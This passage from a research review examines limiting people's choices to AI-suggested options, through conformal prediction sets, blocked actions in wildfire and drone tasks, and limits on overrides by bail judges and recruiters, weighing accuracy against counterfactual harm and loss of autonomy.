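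On the emotion task, banning answers from outside the conformal list could have prevented only a minority of errors. About 41% of people's answers were wrong, but only about 8% of their answers came from outside the list. Even if all of those were wrong, about four-fifths of the errors were wrong choices from within the list. Preventing those would require a better list or people who are better at choosing from it.

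*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) cites a 2021 study of a Google tool that suggests possible skin conditions. Doctors and nurses using the tool improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. This supports giving clinicians a list, but it does not show whether they would do better if they had to choose from it.

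### Finding the best length

A shorter list is easier to choose from but more likely to lack the right label. The method for finding the best length assumes monotonicity, which means that shortening a list does not make people less likely to choose the right label, as long as the list still contains it. This is plausible because a shorter list has fewer wrong labels to choose from.

To test the assumption, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez sorted the images into five groups by difficulty and the participants into two groups by skill. They then compared success rates for lists of different lengths, counting only lists that contained the right label. People did better with shorter lists, except on the easiest images, which almost everyone got right anyway.

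The search method relies on a stronger version of the assumption, which applies to each person and image. Under this version, someone who picks the right label from a long list would also have picked it from any shorter list containing it. No experiment can confirm this directly, because the same person can't see an image for the first time with both lists.

The stronger assumption makes the search much faster. A calibration set of 120 images gives only 120 possible thresholds, and the system has to find the one with the highest joint accuracy. The slow way is to try each in turn on new cases. The faster way starts with the middle threshold and uses each answer to infer what would have happened with others:

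- If the person picks the right label, they would also have been right with every shorter list that contains it, and wrong with every shorter list that does not.
- If they pick a wrong label although the right one is on the list, they would also have been wrong with every longer list.
- If the right label is missing, they would have been wrong with every shorter list too, because those lists lack it as well.

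Each answer settles the result for at least half of the unresolved thresholds, so about seven answers give a result for all 120. The system repeats this process and drops a threshold once its plausible range of accuracy lies entirely below another's.

In tests using the participants' answers, this search lost fewer right answers along the way than standard methods did. It also found a more accurate setting than an earlier method that relied on a simplified model of how people choose. When the researchers broke the assumption by shuffling people's successes and failures across list lengths for every image, one version of the search still found a setting whose accuracy was only 3.8% below the best. The search requires someone to find out the right answer after each case, at least during a trial period.

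The best list length also depends on the person. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extremes, an expert who recognises the right label whenever it is on the list and someone who picks from the list at random. The random guesser does better with a short list if it usually contains the right label. The expert's accuracy equals the share of lists that contain the right label, so restricting the expert to a list can only rule out right answers. Most people fall between these extremes, and a list length that suits the public may be too short for specialists.

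Even at its best length, a conformal list may leave off the wrong labels. The method always keeps the labels the classifier rates highest, whether or not people can tell them apart. De Toni and colleagues give an example with three labels, here called A, B and C, which have a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of being right. The person never confuses B with C, but often mistakes either for A, and guesses at random when the answer is A. They are right 49% of the time when choosing from all three labels, but 60% of the time when choosing from only B and C, because they are then right whenever the answer is B or C. A conformal list would never offer only B and C, because A has the highest probability.

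De Toni and colleagues designed a procedure that also accounts for which labels a person tends to confuse. It raised the simulated person's accuracy from 91.9% to 92.5% on images as noisy as those in the experiment, and from 86.0% to 87.4% on noisier ones. These gains are small, and the procedure had the advantage of using an exact model of the simulated person's mistakes.

### Right answers that the list blocks

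In the three-label example, leaving out A raises accuracy by 11 percentage points, but it also makes the person wrong on every A case. Choosing from all three labels, they would have got a third of those cases right. Straitouri and colleagues study this kind of harm, which they call counterfactual harm. It occurs when a person using the system gets a case wrong that they would have got right without it. Under the stronger monotonicity assumption, a strict list causes such harm only when it leaves out the true label and the person would have chosen that label without the list.

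An invented example with 1,000 images shows how accuracy and harm can rise together. The person working alone labels 760 correctly, and the classifier labels 850 correctly.

| Arrangement | True label missing | Right alone but blocked | Newly right | Final right answers | Joint accuracy | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 760 | 76.0% | 0% |
| Long lists | 20 | 9 | 103 | 854 | 85.4% | 0.9% |
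| Medium lists | 40 | 18 | 128 | 870 | 87.0% | 1.8% |
| Short lists | 90 | 50 | 150 | 860 | 86.0% | 5.0% |
| One label (AI alone) | 150 | 100 | 190 | 850 | 85.0% | 10.0% |

People are most accurate when they choose from medium lists. These lists correct 128 of their wrong answers but also make them get 18 wrong that they would have got right alone. If the images were patients' scans, those 18 patients would be worse off because of the system, even though the clinic made 110 fewer errors overall. Automation causes the most harm by this measure, because it gets 100 answers wrong that the person would have got right, but it is still more accurate than the person alone.

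### Setting a limit on harm

An organisation can choose the highest harm rate it will accept and use only lists that stay within it. The method for doing this is conformal risk control, which extends conformal prediction from missing labels to other kinds of error. People first label a set of n images without any help. For each possible list length, the organisation counts the images that someone labelled correctly but whose true label the list would leave out. It then chooses the shortest lists for which

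(blocked right answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the harm limit

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next case will be harmful. With 1,000 images and a limit of 1%, the lists may block at most nine right answers. This permits the long lists in the table but rules out the medium ones, so joint accuracy falls from 87.0% to 85.4%. With only 120 images, the lists may block none. With a small calibration set, the method may therefore reject lists that would in fact meet the limit.

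The organisation can estimate the system's harm before anyone uses it, because the estimate requires only people's unaided answers and the lists they would have seen.

Straitouri and colleagues applied the method to the noisy photographs from the 2023 experiment, using both simulated choices and the real participants' answers. Every setting that shortened the lists caused some harm, and the most accurate settings exceeded a 1% limit on harm. This can happen because harm includes only the right answers lost, while accuracy also reflects those gained. In the table, shortening the lists from long to medium adds 25 right answers and loses 9, which raises accuracy but takes harm over the limit.

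The conflict between limiting harm and maximizing accuracy may be mild in practice. According to an appendix to the study, settings with harm close to 1% were the most accurate, so meeting the limit would probably have reduced accuracy only slightly. On less distorted photographs, there was hardly any trade-off.

The harm estimates depend on the stronger monotonicity assumption. If only the weaker one holds, someone who is right alone might pick a wrong label even from a list that contains the right one. On average, people using such lists would still fail no more often than they would alone, but different people could be failing. Harm for the medium lists in the table could then be anywhere from 1.8% to 23.6%. The upper figure adds the 218 images that the person gets wrong alone although the true label is on the list. Straitouri and colleagues often found a wide range in their data too,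 so a hospital that could not rely on the stronger assumption would have only a loose guarantee about harm.

This measure compares a person using the strict list with a person who has no AI. Many organisations already give their staff AI advice, which can also lead people away from right answers. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people could ignore the list, yet those with a list did worse than those without one on several kinds of object that the classifier recognised poorly. For an organisation deciding whether to remove the "Other" option, the relevant loss is the right answers people would have found by using it.

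A limit on the average harm rate also allows the harm to fall mostly on one group. A list that blocks nine right answers in 1,000 images meets the 1% limit. But if all nine are among the 50 images that show one rare condition, the list blocks the right answer in 18% of those images. An organisation could set a separate limit for each group or condition, but it would need enough calibration cases for each, and these are hardest to find for the rare conditions that a short list is most likely to leave out.

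## A wildfire game and a drone task in which some actions are blocked

In many jobs, unlike in labeling photographs, each decision changes the situation the person faces next, as when a fire officer sends the only free crew to one side of a forest. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* tests limiting people to a short list of actions in a task of this kind. Its 1,600 participants, members of the public paid to take part online, played 16,000 rounds of a game about a forest fire.

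### How the game limits the player

The forest is a grid of 10 by 10 tiles, each of which is healthy, burning or burnt. At every step, the player puts out the fire on one burning tile, and the other fires may spread to adjacent healthy tiles. A fire left alone goes out after three steps. Burnt tiles stay burnt, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left when nothing is on fire.

Each healthy tile shows between one and nine trees. Every tree adds 10 percentage points to the chance that a burning neighbour sets the tile alight. A tile with three trees and two burning neighbours has a 51% chance of catching fire (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). If the player puts out one of the neighbours, the chance falls to 30%. A good player weighs many such chances at once and considers where the fire will go next.

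The AI is a neural network trained on 150,000 games. It scores each burning tile by estimating how well the rest of the game will go if the player puts out that tile now. The system rescales the scores so that the best tile has 1 and the worst has 0, then blocks every tile that scores more than ε (epsilon) below the best. The designers choose a value of ε between 0 and 1. Blocked tiles look faded, and the player can't select them.

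Suppose five tiles are burning, with scores of 1.00, 0.96, 0.91, 0.72 and 0. The player may choose among the first three if ε is 0.1, and among the first four if ε is 0.3. If ε is 1, the player may choose any of the five and has full control. If ε is 0, only the top-scoring tile remains, so the AI in effect decides.

The player gets more choice when several tiles score nearly as well as the best. But when only two tiles are burning, the rescaling gives one a score of 1 and the other 0 unless they tie, so at an ε of 0.1 the player has no choice, even if the two are almost equally good.

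### What the best setting achieved

Players did best when ε was between about 0.08 and 0.12. At the best setting, they did 29.65% better on average than people with full control and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. Results are based on how many tiles catch fire, with later losses counting slightly less, so these percentages are roughly reductions in tiles lost.

If people with full control lost 50 tiles a game (an invented figure), the AI alone would lose about 36.0, and people choosing from its list would lose about 35.2. The AI alone would therefore account for 14.0 of the 14.8 tiles saved. The result still counts as complementarity, but the person saves less than one additional tile per game.

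The lead over the AI was statistically significant, and several settings of ε produced a lead. The measured lead may be somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best setting and measured its lead on the same games, and they report no check on new ones. In principle, the best setting can't do worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, because the settings range from one to the other.

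The gain probably arose because the AI's scores were imperfect and people sometimes chose better among tiles with similar scores. With a better network, people might therefore add nothing. Private information can't explain the gain, because players and the AI saw the same forest. In a real fire, an officer might know that a road is closed or that a crew is exhausted. The officer's choice could then improve the result by much more than 2.31%, but blocking the right action could also do more harm.

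An organisation that must keep a person in charge has a strong reason to limit that person's choices, since doing so cut losses by almost a third in this game. An organisation free to automate would be paying someone to make every decision for a further gain of 2.31% over the AI alone. That might be worthwhile if each tile stood for a village, but hardly if it stood for a few seconds' delay in a warehouse. People choosing from the list did better than the AI or people with full control, both on average and across the whole spread of results. The study does not measure counterfactual harm.

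### How the search finds the right amount of choice

The best ε depends on how people play, so the designers have to find it by trial. Testing 100 evenly spaced settings equally often would use most of the games on poor ones. The study's search method needs fewer games because similar settings give similar results. The system ensures this by adding a tiny random amount to the score of every tile except the best, so that a small change in ε only slightly changes the chance that a tile makes the list.

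The search first divides the scale from 0 to 1 into two halves and tries the midpoint of each. After every round, it drops the ranges that did much worse than the best one and splits the others in half. With the researchers' settings and invented results, the third round could go as follows:

1. Eight ranges are left, each covering an eighth of the scale. People play 64 games at the midpoint of each.
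2. They lose an average of 35, 37, 41 and 44 tiles in the four lowest ranges, and 46, 48, 49 and 50 in the four highest.
3. The search drops any range that lost over 9.6 tiles more than the best one. The best lost 35, so the four ranges that lost more than 44.6 go.
4. The search splits the other four ranges in half. In the fourth round, people play 256 games at the midpoint of each of the eight new ranges, and the permitted gap shrinks to 4.8 tiles.

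The permitted gap is wide at first because the best setting in a range may be some way from its midpoint. As the ranges narrow, a midpoint becomes a better guide to the settings around it.

For the same number of games, this search found better settings than testing evenly spaced ones did. It still needs many games, with 2,048 in the fourth round of the example alone. The researchers ran it on results they had already recorded, and the run they show in detail drew from those results 30,000 times, nearly twice the number of games people had played. A fire service can't hold thousands of trial fires, so it would have to do most of its tuning in simulation. Before the main study, the researchers also used simulated players, modelled on 30 volunteers, to find the most promising part of the scale.

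### A drone emergency with one, two, four or six actions

The wildfire study recorded players' moves and scores, but not how they felt about the blocked tiles. In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) looked at both performance and motivation in an online experiment with 274 people. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone flying itself, along with readings such as its battery level and the wind speed. Ten seconds before the end of each video, something went wrong, such as a propeller failing or the drone coming too close to trees.

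The screen then showed six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately, and the person had seven seconds to choose one. Depending on their group, people could select one, two, four or all six of the actions, and the screen greyed out the rest as not recommended by the AI, which was simulated. In the first nine emergencies, exactly one action saved the drone, and people could always select it. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so the researchers left that emergency out of the accuracy figures.

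People who could select only one action were right almost every time and clearly more accurate than the other groups. Accuracy tended to fall as the number of selectable actions rose from two to six, but the overall differences among those three groups were not statistically significant. In a model of accuracy at three points in the task, the group with six actions began about 15 percentage points behind the group with two, but had caught up by the ninth emergency.

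How the researchers chose the extra actions may explain why two actions were not clearly better than six. They kept the ones that people in an earlier study had picked most often, so the group with two actions had to tell the right one from a tempting mistake. The driver with three possible routes did better only when the app removed the route she confused with the best one. Removing the most tempting mistakes might have helped the drone group more.

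The table shows average ratings and decision times after the first and ninth emergencies, calculated from the study's statistical model. Autonomy means feeling free to make one's own decisions, and meaningfulness means feeling that the work matters. Both ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Selectable actions | Autonomy, 1st | Autonomy, 9th | Meaningfulness, 1st | Meaningfulness, 9th | Decision time, 1st | Decision time, 9th |
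|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4.31 | 4.17 | 4.96 | 4.72 | 4.0 s | 2.9 s |
| Two | 4.62 | 4.81 | 5.08 | 5.18 | 4.5 s | 3.6 s |
| Four | 4.54 | 4.82 | 4.96 | 5.27 | 3.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Six | 4.76 | 5.05 | 5.27 | 5.43 | 4.1 s | 3.6 s |

Over the whole task, people with only one available action decided faster and felt less autonomous than each of the other groups. They also found the work less meaningful than people with two or six actions did. Their autonomy ratings were 0.3 points below the average of the other groups at the first emergency and 0.7 points below it at the ninth. For meaningfulness, the gap grew from 0.1 to 0.6 points. The autonomy gap widened mostly because people who had a choice gave higher ratings as the task went on. Enjoyment of the task did not differ clearly between groups.

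The autonomy result partly follows from the questionnaire's wording. One of the two autonomy questions was whether the available actions were so restrictive that people could "hardly make my own decisions", which nearly describes having only one action. The drop in meaningfulness is more informative because the questions about it don't mention choice.

When only one action can be selected, the person decides only whether to click it in time. This is closer to automation with a person pressing the button than to bounded control. The study found no clear difference in autonomy or meaningfulness between two, four and six actions. Faas and colleagues therefore suggest that a limit may reduce motivation only slightly, as long as it leaves some choice. But the study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small reduction.

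### What the drone task leaves open

The drone task can't show how much a limit can reduce accuracy, because its limit never blocked the right action. Suppose instead that the one action the AI offers is wrong in 100 of 1,000 emergencies. People who can select only that action will save at most 900 drones, however alert they are. If people with all six actions would save 700, the limit helps, but if they would save 950, it lowers the number saved. Faas and colleagues warn that near-perfect recommendations are unusual.

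Among people who had a choice, accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher for each extra point in their autonomy rating. Feeling in control may help people decide well, or success may have made them feel more in control. The second explanation is possible because participants learned after every emergency whether they had saved the drone, and rated their autonomy only after that.

People who found the work more meaningful took longer to decide but were no more accurate. They may have been thinking harder, or the others may have just wanted to finish. Ten emergencies in a 40-minute session can't show whether a loss of meaning eventually makes people careless. The participants also weren't drone pilots, who might mind losing their choices more.

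Faas and colleagues also discuss a 2021 experiment by de Vreede, Raghavan and de Vreede, in which some participants always saw the AI's support and others chose each time whether to reveal it. Here, too, the participants with less choice felt less autonomous but performed better. They could still overrule the AI's advice, but they could not avoid seeing it. Faas and colleagues suspect that the participants who could choose performed worse because they used the mostly accurate support less often.

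### Changing the inputs to change the answer

People who can't change a decision may still be able to change the information it is based on. Strich, Mayer and Fiedler (2021) studied loan officers whose main tasks were to enter information into an AI system and tell applicants its decision. According to Faas and colleagues, the officers began altering the information they entered to influence the outcome again.

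In effect, this is an override that leaves no record. Suppose the system approves loans for people who earn at least £32,000, and an officer enters £32,500 for an applicant who earns £30,000. The log shows that the AI approved the loan and nobody overrode it. If the applicant defaults, the lender will count the loan as an AI error. If the lender later trains the system on these records, the training data will include a default by someone earning £32,500.

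The false figure might lead to a better decision, for instance if the officer knew that the applicant was about to start a better-paid job. But the lender could not learn from it, because it would not know that the officer had disagreed. If officers could override the AI openly, or even just ask to and be refused, the lender would at least know which cases its staff thought the AI had got wrong. If they can do neither, the lender can't tell whether they agree with the system or are getting around it. Checking entries against payslips would expose some false figures, though not those that rest on an officer's judgement.

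### Disengagement when decisions seem to change nothing

Having a choice doesn't guarantee that the work feels worthwhile. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and commented on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors could largely decide how to do this and rated their autonomy highly.

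The tutors nevertheless found the work repetitive, and all eight questioned whether their comments made any difference. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students, so the assistant's instructions changed only once, in the ninth week. Over the term, the tutors mentioned the oversight task less and less in their weekly meetings. When they became able to message students, one tutor used the feature to send corrections to the AI instead.

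The tutors reviewed finished conversations with no limit on overrides, and eight people in one course are too few to generalise from. Still, their experience is relevant to the drone results. If a little choice is enough to keep people feeling autonomous, as those results might suggest, an employer could offer choices that hardly matter. Faas and colleagues warn against this in the drone study. People might not notice over ten emergencies, but the tutors, who had real freedom in how they worked, were asking within weeks whether it had any effect.

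### Practice and skill

A person who no longer makes certain decisions may also become worse at them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who oversee AI need better support. They review research linking prolonged use of automated systems to weaker critical thinking and poorer detection of mistakes. They connect this research to an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

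*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues in which people worked on fractions or reading questions with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. In the fractions test, they then solved 57% of the problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant, and gave up on more of them. Suddenly losing help could also lower people's scores for a while, so this may not mean a lasting loss of skill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it is hard to distinguish such short-term adaptation from longer-lasting changes.

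This evidence is about AI help in general, not blocked actions. The effect of limiting people's choices probably depends on how they are limited. Someone choosing among three burning tiles still practises comparing them, but gets less practice at spotting a good tile in the whole forest. Someone who can select only one action practises neither skill. To test this directly, researchers could have people work with a short list for several weeks, then take it away and compare them with people who had full control throughout.

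If limits do erode skill, the lost skill could become a reason to tighten them. In the shop example, the manager's noise has a variance of 9, and the best weight on their adjustments is 0.31. If lack of practice raised the variance to 12, the best weight would fall to 0.25. The shop would see worse adjustments and tighten the limit, which would leave the manager with even less practice. The manager would then be less able to help when a competitor closed and the AI's forecasts went wrong, which is when the shop would most need to relax the limit.

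## Bail judges and recruiters who may always overrule the algorithm

When people can always overrule the algorithm, every override takes effect, so the records contain all the decisions that a limit would have blocked. Bail courts in the United States are one of the best-studied examples. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, often with an algorithm's risk score and recommendation. Counting the errors that overrides correct and the errors they introduce would show whether a limit could help. However, the records can't show which defendants were jailed unnecessarily, because nobody can observe how they would have behaved if released.

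### Outcomes that nobody sees

Defendants released before trial may miss a court date or be arrested again, which researchers call pretrial misconduct. Nobody learns whether it was necessary to detain the others, because they had no opportunity for such misconduct. This is an example of the selective-labels problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes become known.

Suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and an algorithm would also have released 800, including 700 of the same people. Of those 700, 90 commit misconduct. Another 30 commit misconduct among the 100 whom only the judge would release, so the judge's misconduct rate is 120 out of 800, or 15%. The algorithm would have released 100 people whom the judge kept in jail. Its rate would have been about 11% if none of them had committed misconduct and about 24% if all of them had, so the court's records can't show whether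 the judge or the algorithm chose better.

The data on 62 judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) are also missing some outcomes. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether the missing outcomes are filled in with the best case or the worst.

They got a much narrower answer from the way the court assigns cases. Judges work in shifts, and among defendants arriving at the same time and place, it is close to chance which judge hears whom. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, which makes three steps possible:

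1. Take all defendants whose risk score is at or below some cutoff. If the court released all of them, the expected misconduct rate would be the same whichever judge had their cases.
2. For each judge, plot the share of this group that the judge released against the misconduct rate among those released. Extend the line through these points to a release rate of 100%. The value there estimates how much misconduct would follow if the algorithm released the whole group.
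3. Repeat this for other cutoffs to get the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate. Then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The third step keeps lenient judges from looking worse merely because they are lenient. A judge who releases 90% of defendants is compared with an algorithm that also releases 90%. The extended line is the weak point, but it doesn't have to extend far because many judges released nearly everyone with a low score.

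### What 62 judges added to the algorithm

The study covers 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm was a simple points system based on facts such as age and earlier arrests. It recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release, or 18% of all recommendations. They usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The law let them consider only the risk of misconduct, which gives the study a clear standard for a good decision.

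Misconduct among defendants whom judges released was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, with a margin of error of about 12 points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than a lottery releasing the same number of defendants would have, although this figure is much less certain. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted.

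These figures give the net effect of all a judge's departures from the algorithm's ranking. A judge in the 90% may have made many good overrides, and the study doesn't show what would happen if the court allowed only some overrides.

In the study, releasing every defendant would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released from 15.9% to about 14.7%, but it would have increased the total amount of misconduct. The court released only 83% of defendants, so about 13 of every 100 defendants committed misconduct. If it had released everyone, about 15 would have. Detention therefore prevented some misconduct, but judges were poor at choosing whom to detain.

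The judges might have had a different goal, such as preventing violence while tolerating missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis separately for missed court dates, new arrests and violent arrests, and found similar results. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. A more advanced algorithm would have beaten 95% of them.

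### How the better judges differed

The study splits the judges into two groups by skill. The group it calls high-skill includes every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so it is broader than the 10%. As a group, these judges had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave nearly the same weight to the facts it used, so the difference seems to lie in how they used information the algorithm did not use. Judges in the weaker group were less willing than the other judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people with warning signs that did predict it, such as a charge of violence against an adult.

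The weaker group also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After judges heard the case of a person accused of a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else, the weaker group's release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger group's rate barely changed.

In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the stronger group gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and ability to pay, and less to race. These judges also required money bail less often and ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions more often. Such conditions may prevent misconduct. If so, part of the stronger group's advantage comes from these conditions, and limiting judges' power to overrule the release recommendation would not remove that part.

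### A trial in which following the algorithm did worse

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to contradict the city study. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases in which chance determined whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. This tool scores the risk of missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge chose between cash bail, which defendants must pay to go free, and release on a signature. The judge made an error by setting cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new crime if released on a signature (needless bail), or by releasing on a signature someone who then committed one (a missed risk).

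Random assignment solves the selective-labels problem when comparing decisions made with and without the scores. Both groups of cases should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases five fewer of these people per 100 cases when shown the scores, five more must have faced bail needlessly. The researchers can therefore calculate how the scores changed the number of errors without knowing the total in either group. The algorithm never decided cases alone, so they can calculate only a range for how it would have performed.

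According to the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, showing the judge the scores reduced the share of decisions that differed from the recommendation from 30.1% to 24.5%, but did not measurably change the judge's accuracy. Following every recommendation automatically would have imposed needless bail on clearly more people than the judge did, with no clear reduction in missed risks. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts as the tool, was also harsher than the judge.

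How much worse the algorithm looks than the judge depends on how heavily each type of error is weighted. The judge was clearly better if one needless bail decision was at least 1.78 times as bad as one missed risk. At the lower ratios the researchers tried, neither was clearly better. They describe the results as an illustration of their method because they had data on only about 40% of the trial's cases.

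### How both results can be true

In the trial, the algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. The comparison therefore penalizes the algorithm for being harsher than the judge. The city study removes any difference in harshness by holding the release rate fixed. An algorithm could do worse than a judge in the first comparison but better in the second, as in this invented example, where 250 of 1,000 people would commit a new crime if released on a signature.

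| Who decides | People given cash bail | Needless bail | Missed risks | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Algorithm with its own cutoff | 360 | 220 | 110 | 330 |
| Algorithm with the judge's bail rate | 250 | 135 | 135 | 270 |

The algorithm makes 30 more errors than the judge with its own cutoff, but 30 fewer if the cutoff is changed so that it sets bail for as many people as the judge does, because it ranks people by risk better. If a missed risk is three times as bad as needless bail, the algorithm's errors add up to 550 units of harm even with its own cutoff, compared with 600 for the judge's.

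The studies also tested different tools, and the city study counted missed court dates together with new arrests, while the trial's main results cover only new crimes. In the trial, the same judge decided cases with and without the scores, and that judge may have been as good as the best 10% of judges in the city study.

The city study also didn't include judges working without an algorithm, so it can't show whether the scores helped them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this as a separate question from whether an algorithm outperforms a judge. They conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

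The harshness of the recommendations also determines what a limit on overrides would do. When the judge in Dane County saw the scores, about 70% of departures from the recommendation were towards leniency, so a limit would mostly have meant more cash bail. In the city study, over half of the overrides were towards harshness, so a limit could have led to more releases. An organisation considering a limit should first check whether people are correcting the algorithm's ranking or just its cutoff. If the cutoff is the problem, changing it may remove the reason for many overrides.

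### Recruiters and the better AI

Employers face the same selective-labels problem, since they can see how long the people they hired stay but not how long those they rejected would have stayed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who could make exceptions to the results of a job test, and measured the quality of hires by how long they stayed in the job. According to Angelova and colleagues' summary of the study, managers who overrode the test more often made worse hires overall. Length of stay is an imperfect measure, because a very good employee may soon leave for a better job.

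The hiring result suggests focusing scrutiny on managers who make many exceptions. Among the bail judges, however, how often they overrode the algorithm had no clear relationship with skill, so limiting frequent overriders could have restricted good and bad judges alike.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a job that required mathematics. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skill, so he avoided the problem of missing outcomes and could check decisions about rejected applicants too. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with a weaker, better or perfect one, and they knew roughly how accurate theirs was.

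Recruiters with the better AI assessed applicants less accurately than those with the weaker AI. They also spent less time on each application and followed the AI more readily. Dell'Acqua argues that this happened because a good AI gives people less reason to make an effort. The effect came mainly from experienced recruiters, who improved on the weaker AI's advice but made assessments worse when they departed from the perfect AI's advice.

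In *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), the economist Jason Collins draws a different lesson from the same experiment. The weaker AI was right about 75% of the time and the better one about 85%. He calculates that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. Overruling the better AI therefore added about 11 more errors per 100 applications than it fixed. Collins points out that recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted all of the better AI's recommendations. The two accounts are compatible if recruiters skimmed the applications but still overruled the AI when something struck them as wrong.

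Collins worked out these figures from a table in the working paper and had to assume which statistical model it used. He also doubts that the difference between the two AIs would replicate. The descriptions that recruiters read differed in both tone and stated accuracy, and one of the main results barely reached statistical significance. These doubts matter less when deciding whether to limit overrides, because the 11-point loss comes from comparing recruiters with their own AI, not with another group.

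Banning overrides would have raised accuracy to about 85% for recruiters with the better AI and made almost no difference for those with the weaker one. The task suited a ban because recruiters judged only mathematical ability and worked from paper. In ordinary hiring, they might also have private information from an interview or a former employer.

### Discretion for people with a good record

If one judge in ten improves on the algorithm, a court could let that judge override it and require the others to follow its recommendation. The theory favours separate limits for people who differ in skill, provided that the organisation can tell them apart. Differences in skill do seem to last. Angelova and colleagues split the cases of 54 judges into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose predicted misconduct rate from the first half was one point above the algorithm's had, on average, a rate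 0.69 points above it in the second. But they warn that the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show how well each one performs.

It can take hundreds of overrides to tell whether a reviewer's overrides help. In yes/no decisions where both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help if more than half of them are right. A hypothetical reviewer's overrides are right 55% of the time in the long run. After 50 overrides, chance alone could easily put the share of correct ones anywhere between 41% and 69%. After 500, the range is still 51% to 59%.

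Suppose an organisation has 100 reviewers, of whom 10 are right in 55% of their overrides and the other 90 are right in 45%. The table shows which reviewers would earn discretion under three rules, and how often those reviewers' later overrides would be right.

| Record required | Good reviewers who qualify | Poor reviewers who qualify | Later overrides that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half right out of 50 | 7 of 10 | 18 of 90 | 48% |
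| At least 30 right out of 50 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 90 | 51% |
| More than half right out of 500 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 54% |

After 50 overrides, most of the reviewers who pass the easier test are poor but lucky. Later overrides by those who pass would on balance add errors, so the organisation would do better to allow none. The stricter test keeps out nearly all the poor reviewers, but also 7 of the 10 good ones. Even a reviewer who got exactly 30 of 50 right is slightly more likely to be poor than good, because there are many more poor reviewers. Only the record of 500 overrides separates good reviewers from poor ones well.

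A bail judge would need decades to build such a record. Judges in the city study overrode the algorithm an average of about 110 times each in nearly three and a half years. In just over half of these cases, the judge detained someone the algorithm would have released, so nobody could see whether the override was right. That leaves about 50 overrides per judge with a visible outcome. At that pace, 500 would take more than 30 years, and the algorithm and the law would probably have changed by then. A company whose staff handle dozens of cases a day and soon learn the results could build the same record in months.

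Counting right and wrong overrides would also be misleading. Most people stay out of trouble after release, so a judge who released defendants at random would seem to be right most of the time. It is fairer to compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, but this only works if cases are assigned to judges at random. If a hospital sends its hardest patients to its best doctors, those doctors could have the worst records.

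The results give little support for using personal background to decide who may overrule the algorithm. Experience, sex, race and political affiliation showed no clear relationship with skill. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the stronger group, but the margin of error was about 23 points. Denying discretion to all former officers on this evidence would be unfair to the good ones and might not improve accuracy much.

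### Fairness and incentives under such a scheme

When every judge may overrule the algorithm, a defendant's chance of release depends heavily on the judge. Release rates among judges in the city ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%. If only some judges may overrule it, that chance could depend on whether the judge has earned the right, but requiring most judges to follow the same recommendations would narrow the range. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to produce smaller gaps in release between white and non-white defendants with the same risk of misconduct.

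The scheme could also change how people decide while they are trying to qualify. Judges who want to protect their record have a reason to err towards detention, because an unnecessary detention never shows up as a mistake. They might also override the algorithm only in easy cases, where their private information adds little.

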